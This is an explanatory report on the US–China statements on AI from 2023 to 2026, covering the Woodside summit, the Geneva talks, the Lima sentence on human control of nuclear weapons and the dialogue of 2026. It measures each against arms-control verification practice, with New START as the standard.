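# The US–China statements on AI of 2023 and 2024, and why none could be verified

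## What a summit statement is and what verification requires

Between November 2023 and November 2024, the United States and China took three steps on artificial intelligence (AI). On 15 November 2023, in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. On 14 May 2024, officials from the two governments met once for such talks, in Geneva. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

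None of the three came with a declaration of what either side possessed, an inspection, or any other way for one government to check on the other. Most summit statements lack such measures, though nuclear arms treaties since the 1980s have usually had them.

### How governments publish the result of a summit

Leaders often leave a summit without signing anything together, and each government then publishes its own summary, called a readout. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), its account of the Woodside summit, is typical. Sentences whose subject is "the two leaders" record what the Americans took to be common ground. Others give what Biden alone "emphasized" or "underscored" on Taiwan, human rights and Ukraine. Xi is never the sole subject of a sentence. The Chinese government published its own account, with different emphases. Diplomats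 sometimes agree beforehand on a line that appears in both readouts, but they are not required to.

The two governments' accounts of one meeting can therefore differ. According to the American readout of Xi's visit to Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (super intelligence is the Trump administration's official term for AI), with the next exchange due by November, and to form a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence and strategy site, compared this with a Chinese passage in which the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI". Anyone who wanted to hold Beijing to the November date would first have to show that Beijing had accepted it.

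A joint text removes that problem. After Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published the same declaration. The versions differed mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). But agreeing on the words did little to make them binding. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, and Putin said that the statement would not force countries to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The declaration's best-known sentence, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeats a US–Soviet statement of November 1985 and contains nothing that anyone could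 count or inspect.

### Treaties, political commitments and weaker undertakings

A treaty binds its parties under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, and the injured party may lawfully suspend some of its own obligations in response. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. A government that breaks one loses some reputation, and perhaps whatever the other side then decides to withhold, but the other side has no legal claim.

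Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps meant to reduce misunderstanding. Unlike limits on weapons, they leave each side's forces as they were. The standard example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It gave the two governments a way to ask each other what was going on, and the Americans used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to drop. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement of this type. War on the Rocks classes the AI arrangements of September 2026 as confidence-building measures, since they restrain neither country's AI work and include no verification.

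A declaratory statement is weaker still. It announces an intention or a principle but creates no way to check whether anyone keeps to it. It can be hard to distinguish from a political commitment, because leaders "affirm", "welcome" and "agree" in the same paragraph. Perry World House (2026), a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote two years after Lima that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have still made no formal commitment to renounce one. On that reading, the Lima sentence falls short of a formal commitment.

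Whether an undertaking is legally binding does not determine whether it can be checked. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed warheads, was binding but had no verification measures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). The Stockholm Document of 1986, on military activities in Europe, was only a political commitment, yet it let states inspect one another at short notice. *Verification in all its aspects, including the role of the United Nations* (2008), a report by a panel of government experts published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes this case. So the fact that Biden and Xi signed no treaty does not by itself explain why nobody could check what they affirmed, since they could have attached checks to a political commitment.

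### What verification means

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what the other side does, for example by photographing a missile field from a satellite. Verification is using this and any other available information to decide whether the other side is keeping an agreed rule. The UN panel defined it as gathering and analysing information to judge "whether a party is complying with its obligations". Verification is therefore impossible without an obligation, however good the monitoring is.

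Officials from both the United States and China agreed to this definition. The sixteen-member panel that adopted the report by consensus in 2007 included a senior adviser from the US State Department's verification bureau and the director-general for arms control at China's foreign ministry.

The older authority is a set of sixteen principles that the UN Disarmament Commission adopted in 1988 and the General Assembly then commended to its members. Under these principles, adequate and effective verification is an essential element of every arms limitation agreement, and negotiators should address it at the outset and at every later stage. Verification should combine techniques, from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence) to on-site inspections, and provide timely, clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance. The principles also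 make verification depend on the explicit consent of the parties. Without that consent, a state can still gather intelligence on another country but cannot send inspectors there.

The American standard for verification has not required detecting every small violation. The Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that *effectively verifiable* has meant the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. The UN panel noted that violations involving dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, may be impossible to detect, or to prove illicit once detected. It suggested that states that cannot verify with confidence may still want to go ahead with an agreement by other means.

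From the principles, the panel's report and the practice of treaties one can assemble five working parts of a verified agreement:

- a rule precise enough to check;
- a declaration by each side of what it has;
- monitoring that can test the declaration;
- a forum for settling doubts;
- a consequence for breach.

No UN text lists these five parts together, but the panel comes close. It says that the precision of an agreement's language and the means of monitoring written into it help determine whether anyone will notice a violation, and that deterrence needs "clear and assured consequences". The five parts are the standard used here for Woodside, Geneva and Lima. The standard is demanding, and a statement can fail it and still be worth making.

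### The five parts in New START

New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic offensive arms, had all five. The two presidents signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, it entered into force on 5 February 2011, and it expired in February 2026.

Its rule was a set of ceilings that each side had to meet by February 2018:

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
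| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 |

Article III sets out how to count weapons, because numerical limits alone would have left room for disputes. Each reentry vehicle on a missile, the casing that brings a warhead back through the atmosphere, counts as one warhead. A bomber counts as one warhead however many it could carry, which is inaccurate but a rule both sides could apply in the same way. A new missile enters the count when it first leaves the factory, a silo launcher when the builders first install and close the silo door, and a submarine's launchers when the submarine first goes into the water. Satellites can see several of these events, and the negotiators seem to have chosen them with that in mind.

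The two sides also declared their weapons and bases in a shared database, which they updated twice a year. Each had to give its total number of deployed warheads, how many were on land-based and on submarine-launched missiles, and how many were at each missile and submarine base open to inspection. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number. Between updates, the sides notified each other of changes, such as a missile going into storage, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the two countries had agreed in 1987 to create as a confidence-building measure. By early 2021 they had exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

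Each side monitored the other first with its own satellites. Article X barred both from interfering with those satellites or using concealment that would defeat them, except for ordinary cover at missile bases. Inspectors checked what satellites could not see. Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons ("Type One") and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones ("Type Two") (US State Department, 2010).

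In a Type One inspection, the hosts declared how many reentry vehicles sat on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts had to let them check how many it carried. Checking a single missile was useful because the hosts had to declare every figure before they knew which one would be checked. If one missile in ten carried more than declared, ten random picks in a year would have a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, of including at least one such missile. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that the hosts could not guess the choice or swap missiles beforehand. Both countries evidently thought the inspections worthwhile. The Federation of American Scientists counted 328 inspections by early 2021, and two countries using their full quota would have made 324 in the nine years before the pandemic interrupted the visits.

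The forum was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of officials from both sides that had to meet at least twice a year unless they agreed otherwise. Either side could bring it a question about compliance or about a kind of weapon the treaty's drafters had not foreseen. The commission also had to agree each year on how many launches to include in the treaty's exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in a test flight.

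A party could withdraw from New START on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Short of that, the consequence for a breach was whatever the other side could lawfully withhold. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022. On 28 February 2023 it declared the treaty suspended, which Washington considered legally invalid, and stopped sending data and notifications. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes how the United States withheld its own twice-yearly data, notifications and telemetry, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It presented these steps as proportionate, reversible and intended to bring Russia back into compliance. The United States kept observing the treaty's ceilings and still gave notice of missile launches under a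 separate 1988 agreement. Russia did not return to compliance, which shows that a consequence can fail even when both sides have agreed to it in writing or the law provides for it.

The period that followed was the nearest thing to an experiment on the value of the other parts, because the ceilings stayed in place while the declarations, inspections and commission meetings stopped. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the limits. The department could not determine whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 deployed warheads. It judged that Russia was probably close to that number for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the time. Satellites and other intelligence were therefore still good enough to detect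 a militarily significant breach. The United States needed declarations and inspections to determine whether a small breach had occurred, and the State Department conceded that even those would have left some uncertainty about the exact count.

As late as December 2024, Russia reaffirmed that it would respect the ceilings, but it declined to give the United States any information that might have eased American doubts. Washington still regarded the ceilings as legally binding. In practice, Russia's promise had become a declaratory statement that the United States could choose whether to believe.

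The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for a time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) that the United States showed no interest because it was unwilling to cap its own arsenal while China's grew. Some Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow remain in force, including one from September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, but they deal with miscalculation and misreading and do not limit weapons.

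## The Woodside agreement to hold talks and the Geneva meeting

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, their armed forces had not been in regular contact for more than a year, since Beijing cut off defence talks in August 2022. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) noted in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that none of the military channels the leaders reopened that day was new. The government talks on AI were new, and the two governments described them differently from the first day.

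### Two accounts of 15 November 2023

According to the one sentence on AI in the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer through talks between the two governments.

The same readout is more definite on other subjects. The leaders welcomed a new working group on narcotics and resumed two named series of military meetings, as well as telephone calls between theatre commanders. For AI, the White House gave no date and named no body or level of official. Its list of ten subjects on which officials would continue consulting, from maritime affairs to disability, included arms control but not AI.

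Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published a two-sentence notice, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), which the Chinese government posted on its website. It says the presidents "agreed" to set up government talks on AI and does not mention risk, safety or advanced systems. According to Huang and colleagues, the longer Chinese statement on the summit put AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics, on which the governments should cooperate through existing or new channels. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of their commentary, judged the Chinese wording vaguer than the American.

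He was right about the subject of the talks, but Xinhua's verb is firmer on whether they would take place. Leaders who agree to establish talks break their word if none follow, while leaders who only affirm a need for talks do not. The difference in subject mattered more once the delegations met. A Chinese official who complained about chip exports would have strayed from the topic under the American wording but not under the Chinese wording.

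In the days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported from unnamed sources that the presidents were set to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Neither the White House readout nor the Xinhua notice contains a pledge about AI in weapons. It is unclear whether the newspaper's sources were wrong or negotiators dropped the pledge from a draft. The Lima sentence, a year later, covered the nuclear part of the forecast. A looser version of the part on autonomous weapons came up in an American television interview in November 2026.

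### The one promise that anyone could check

That left what Sheehan called a "modest deliverable", an agreement to set up formal discussions. Neither side had made clear what form they would take or what they would cover. Woodside had at most one of the five parts of a verified agreement, a rule precise enough to check. Even that is true only if the rule is read narrowly as a commitment to hold talks, since anyone could find out whether the two governments held them.

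A promise to hold talks needs no monitoring, because both parties attend them. This one was also easy to keep, since a single meeting of any length, between officials of any rank, would have satisfied either text. The rest of the American sentence, on addressing risks and improving safety, contained no measurable commitment. Either government could have claimed to honour it by citing a domestic regulation that it would have issued anyway.

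Even a promise to talk has some value between these two countries, because Beijing has often withheld talks. Isaac Kardon, who wrote the military part of the Carnegie commentary, described a long pattern in which China suspends defence contacts to show displeasure and then trades their resumption for something else. China could use a meeting on AI as leverage in the same way.

The two governments kept the promise on 14 May 2024, one day short of six months after Woodside.

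### Preparing for Geneva

In November 2023 it was unclear who would represent China in the talks, and Sheehan pointed to two candidates. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had led the drafting of China's AI rules and of the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that Xi announced at the Belt and Road Forum. The Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit in Britain earlier that month. Sheehan thought the two had different capabilities and concerns, and that the Americans needed to know which one they were dealing with.

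He also advised Washington not to aim first for binding agreements. He thought the rules each country imposed on its own developers would do more for safety than any bilateral text, so the two sides should begin by learning what those rules were and comparing practices. This was a realistic aim for a first meeting, but it did not address verification, because an official can describe a regulation accurately without showing that companies obey it.

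American expectations for Geneva were close to Sheehan's advice. On 13 May, the day before the meeting, the White House named the heads of its delegation and the three agencies taking part. The purpose was to "exchange views" on how each government understood the risks of advanced AI and what it was trying to do about them. The announcement did not raise the prospect of a joint statement or another round of talks. According to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, neither government expected tangible results, and both sent mid-ranking officials.

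The American description of what Biden and Xi had agreed also changed. In the original readout of November 2023, they affirmed a need to deal with AI risks through government talks. In the announcement of 13 May, they had "noted" the need to address those risks. Two days later, Watson (2024), *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, the official American account of Geneva, said they had affirmed the need "to convene U.S. and PRC government experts". Neither the original readout nor the Xinhua notice uses the word "experts". The change is small and Washington may not have meant anything by it, but it shows how easily a government can revise a commitment that exists only in its own summary. It also bears on a later dispute over who should have attended.

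### Who sat on each side

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and defence staff. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The other delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

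The American statements do not name the head of the Chinese delegation. The Chinese readout does. The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs published it on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. Yang Tao, the director-general of that department, chaired the meeting jointly with Center and Chhabra. The two governments' lists of the Chinese bodies present agree:

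| Chinese body at Geneva | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy; supplied the co-chair |
| Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The Communist Party's foreign-policy staff |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Leads the writing of AI regulation |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Science policy; led the delegation to the British summit |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial and telecommunications policy |
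| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning |

Both of Sheehan's candidates therefore attended, but a foreign ministry office that handles relations with the United States chaired. The ministry's arms control department, which is responsible for international negotiations on AI governance, did not. A second article by Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as part of China–US relations, much as it had treated talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second.

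### What each side raised

The two governments published their readouts separately on 15 May, the day after the meeting. Placed side by side, they look like this:

| Point | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional, constructive |
| What the two sides discussed | Their approaches to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance, and other matters of concern to each side |
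| What both sides accepted | Nothing recorded | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will go on carrying out the leaders' San Francisco consensus |
| Principles put forward | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries rich and poor are to benefit from it | AI should put people first and serve good ends; it should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Continue to build global consensus | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |
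| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| What comes next | The United States affirmed the need for open lines of communication | The San Francisco consensus, as above |

The only joint action in the White House statement on the meeting is an exchange of perspectives, so the Americans recorded no point of agreement. The Chinese recorded two: that AI is both an opportunity and a risk, and that both sides would carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco, the Chinese name for the Woodside summit. Since the presidents had agreed to hold talks, the second point in effect reaffirmed that the two countries should hold them.

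Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The American statement accused China of misusing AI, and the Chinese statement protested against American restrictions. An Associated Press report in Newsday covered both complaints and noted that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. Geopolitechs guessed that the accusation referred to the usual American concerns of surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the administration also had voters in mind with an election coming. The Chinese complaint was easier to interpret because Washington had restricted the sale of advanced chips, and Beijing was linking AI governance to that dispute.

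The two sides also differed on the subject of the meeting. The Americans had come to discuss *advanced* AI systems, meaning the most capable models and any new dangers they bring. The Chinese readout omits "advanced" and covers the risks of AI technology in general, along with measures to promote AI in the economy. In the Geopolitechs English translation, the delegates discuss "other issues of mutual concern", but the Chinese original refers to matters of concern to each side respectively, which leaves room for two separate agendas.

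This stemmed from a disagreement that Geopolitechs' author had encountered in discussions among experts from the two countries over the previous months. The Americans mainly asked whether China took seriously the danger that AI could help someone make or control nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and whether it would adopt controls like theirs. The Chinese experts were more concerned with their country's right to develop AI and how far American export controls and sanctions would go. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation. Chinese companies had long had to watermark AI output, show that their training data was lawful and pass safety evaluations, while the United States relied on voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that might not survive the next election. These experts doubted that Washington was willing or able to regulate its developers.

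Chinese and American experts disagreed about where to negotiate global rules. Chinese experts preferred the United Nations because developing countries have a voice there. American experts wanted to know whether China would also join talks outside it, such as the process that began with the British summit. The American statement from Geneva does not mention the United Nations. It uses the phrase "global consensus" but no words such as "rules" or "standards".

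The most useful part of the Geneva meeting for verification was when each side presented its view of the risks and described the measures it was taking. Both readouts cover this only briefly. Under a treaty, these descriptions would be the basis of a declaration, but at Geneva they were oral and the governments did not publish them. If a Chinese official told the Americans how the Cyberspace Administration evaluates a model, the Americans had no agreed way to check whether it was true. Neither readout mentions testing models, a threshold above which a system counts as dangerous, or military uses of AI.

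Geopolitechs called the Geneva meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still counted it a success, because the two sides had discussed the subject calmly while relations were tense. RSIS saw the meeting as a useful precedent. It achieved the aim the White House had stated the day before, which was to exchange views. But that aim was very modest, and the meeting produced nothing that would have made a second one easier to arrange.

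### Technical experts against diplomats

Two years later, a harsher explanation had become common. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies China's AI development and governance, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Geneva made no meaningful progress because the two governments sent different kinds of people. He wrote that the Americans brought technical experts who wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

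The published lists only partly support this. Singer is right about who led the Chinese side. Yang Tao managed relations with North America and Oceania, while Chhabra and Center both had technology in their job titles. The Chinese readout also supports the complaint about export controls, which the Americans evidently did not consider part of the agenda.

The rest of the Chinese delegation does not fit the description. Four of the six bodies were domestic ministries or regulators, including the agency that writes China's AI rules and the ministry that had gone to the British summit. The American list includes no scientific agency. One would expect the White House and the State Department to send diplomats and security officials. The Commerce Department could have sent security officials or technical staff, since it ran the export controls and also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, whose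 staff tested models. The American statements do not specify which Commerce office sent people.

It isn't possible to tell from a list of ministries whether the delegates were technical experts. The Chinese science ministry could have sent an engineer or someone from its international-relations office, and neither government published the names of its junior delegates. Singer may know more from people who were present. On the public evidence, though, Beijing sent more of its AI regulators than his account suggests and put a diplomat in charge of them. Washington sent officials who specialised in technology policy, which is not the same as technical expertise.

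The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were the bodies most likely to know what Chinese developers had to report to the state, so somebody at the meeting could probably have answered a precise question about it. The published lists do not include anyone whose job was to design an agreement that the other side could check. Arms control officials specialize in that work. In Beijing they belong to a department that did not lead the delegation, and the American statements do not mention the State Department's arms control staff.

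### The second round

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Associated Press in May 2024 that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued. For some months this seemed likely. Geopolitechs read the two statements as a sign that a second round was likely. On 27 and 28 August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi, director of the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office, in Beijing.

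The Chinese press release on those talks, translated in the Geopolitechs newsletter's *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, ends with a list of things the two sides had agreed to continue or arrange. The last item is a second round of the AI dialogue, with no date, place or agenda. As with the promise made at Woodside, anyone could in principle check whether this one was kept, but without a deadline there was never a day on which it was plainly broken.

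The second round almost certainly never happened, as no report of it has come to light. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published in May 2026, traces the dialogue through Geneva, the Lima summit and Trump's return to office without mentioning a second round, although the same newsletter had announced that one was coming. Singer, writing in the same month, compared 2026 directly with 2024. This is an argument from silence, but both governments publicised Geneva within a day and would have had little reason to hide a second round.

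It is hard to establish why the talks stopped. The Biden administration had less than five months left after Sullivan's visit. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Trump's officials to restart the dialogue, but the officials were lukewarm about it, and AI negotiations between the two countries came to centre on chips.

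The Geneva meeting failed Toner's test. The next US–China AI dialogue that either government announced came 28 months later, under a different American president and with different people in charge.

### The dialogue of 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva meeting. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one by then. Geopolitechs pieced together the American position from two television interviews. On Fox News, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices, to keep non-state actors from getting the models.

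The American readout of 2023 stated what the talks were for, but in May 2026 there was no American readout on the point to compare with Guo's words. The only sources for what Washington had agreed to were the remarks of two officials, who described different things.

In an article written the day before the Beijing meeting, Singer hoped for narrower talks than those in Geneva. He wanted the two sides to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, which he thought had become possible because China was taking such risks more seriously. As an example, he cited the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that had run its own evaluations for these risks. He would have limited what the delegates shared, excluding, for example, the methods testers use to get a model to reveal sensitive information. Bessent later described a similar aim.

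The two countries first held the new dialogue in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the Americans along with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. A Xinhua report, published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers the AI part in one sentence at the end and does not say what anyone raised. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Because "first" refers to that mechanism, it does not show whether the ministry regarded Geneva as part of the same series.

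On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and its November date, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) for Axios. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point consensus that was more specific than the Chinese passage War on the Rocks quoted. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the consensus scheduled the next round for November and included a channel for communication about AI incidents. On 28 September, the commerce ministry gave the end of November as the deadline and named He Lifeng and Bessent as heads of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

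This promise was better than the one made at Woodside because it had a deadline, both governments had published it, and two named officials were responsible for keeping it. The two sides did not agree on what to call the subject. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects" the American wording, but kept calling the subject artificial intelligence.

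The dialogue also passed to different officials between 2024 and 2026. A vice-premier and a treasury secretary far outrank the officials who went to Geneva and are more likely to be able to commit their governments, but they also negotiate tariffs. Singer complained that one side had sent the wrong kind of people to Geneva, and the published reports from New York name only economic officials on both sides. Including AI in the trade mechanism gives the two sides a regular occasion to discuss it, which the Geneva dialogue never had, but it also means that trade disputes could disrupt the AI talks.

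Beijing's position on global rules did not change. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, as the Chinese delegation had argued in Geneva, and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

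### The session due by the end of November

Experts expected little from the next session. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government broadcaster VOA, placed it around or during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in mid-November. Sam Bresnick, of the same Georgetown centre as Toner, thought the realistic goal was to discuss how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home, which is close to what the White House had wanted from Geneva. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be near the most the relationship could bear.

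Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state news service Sputnik. He said the United States "expect[ed]" to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to always keep it under human control. Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions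 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Elsewhere in the interview, he limited this to major military actions.

Bessent described something like the pledge on autonomous weapons that the press had forecast in 2023, but neither government had put it in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi speaks about AI in general and does not mention the military. A promise known only from one party's interview is harder to check than the Lima sentence, which at least has a published wording.

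Neither Global Times nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions a session of the AI dialogue in its report of the Shenzhen meeting, and no other report of one has been found. The Straits Times does report the first meeting of the Board of Trade, another body the two presidents had set up that year. Officials held that meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced it on the 19th. The same ministry had announced the deadline for the AI dialogue, so it would probably have announced a session if one had been held.

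That is weaker evidence than the silence about the second round of 2024. Xinhua's first report gave the September session a single sentence, and a short exchange among trade officials in late November could easily have escaped notice. Washington might also count the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen, since the United States had promised only a next "exchange" in its readout. If the session was delayed, the leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The published terms set no consequence for missing the date.

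## The Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at Xi's hotel in Lima, during the annual Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The two governments' accounts of the Woodside and Geneva talks had differed even on what the talks were about, but their accounts of the Lima meeting shared one sentence in almost identical words. In the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed" a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's English text differs only in the verb, which is "stressed". *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), a post in the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, puts the two texts one after the other.

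### The two readouts side by side

The match was almost certainly deliberate. When a reporter remarked to Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the two sides had obviously negotiated the line beforehand, he did not dispute it. The rest of what the two governments published on AI matches less well:

| Subject | White House readout | Chinese foreign ministry text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks so far | A candid and constructive dialogue on AI | The same |
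| United Nations | Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI | The same |
| Risk | A need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety | Nothing |
| Cooperation | More international cooperation; AI for good for all | The same |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same |
| Military AI | A need to weigh the risks and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

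By the Lima meeting, Washington had moved some way towards Beijing's view of the subject. The Woodside readout had referred to the risks of "advanced" AI systems, a word that had divided the two delegations in Geneva, and the Americans dropped it in Lima. The Chinese text still did not mention risk. Neither government mentioned the second round of talks that China had announced in August.

The missing sentence on military AI matters more. The foreign ministry's own text omits it but lists seven lessons that Xi drew from the previous four years, so length probably doesn't explain the omission. Xinhua's reports also omit it, both the Chinese-language one that Han and Yang filed from Lima and the long English one that the commerce ministry posted as *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024). The omission therefore looks like a decision by the Chinese government.

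The White House said "the two leaders" stressed the need for prudence in military AI, which attributes to Xi a position his own government did not publish. The American account may be accurate. Beijing may have omitted the position because it disliked the word "responsible", which was central to an American declaration on military AI that China had not joined. An American official who accused China of imprudence with military AI therefore could not cite a Chinese text endorsing prudence.

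The two UN resolutions that both governments mentioned with approval apply only to AI outside the military domain, so they don't cover control of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution in March 2024 and the Chinese one in July.

### A sentence that does not mention AI

Neither government's version of the nuclear sentence contains the words "artificial intelligence", but its position links it to AI. In the American readout it comes between two sentences on AI, and in the foreign ministry's text it ends a paragraph on AI. The link is closest in Han and Yang's Chinese report, where one long sentence begins with the two countries' dialogue on AI governance and ends with human control.

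Nobody seems to have doubted that the sentence was about AI, and other accounts said so explicitly. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-sentence notice on the Chinese government's English website, reports that the presidents stressed "human control, instead of AI". Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, says they agreed that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

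Because the sentence does not name a technology, it applies to any device that might launch a weapon without a person's decision, including one too simple to be called AI. The two governments also avoided having to define AI, which might have taken their lawyers a long time. But they wrote nothing about what AI may do before the decision, such as identifying an incoming missile or ranking the possible responses. Either country could automate all of that and still claim that a human decides.

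The verb "maintain" implies that both countries already had human control. That is the closest either came to declaring anything about its own forces, and neither described how that control worked. The Lima sentence contained only one of the five parts of a verified agreement, a rule, and it was too loose to check.

### Where the wording came from

The sentence is a shortened version of a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made two years earlier. In June 2022, the British defence ministry promised in its AI strategy that humans would keep political control of the country's nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer, the three countries submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they undertook to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to *informing and executing*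 decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, repeated the commitment for decisions by the president.

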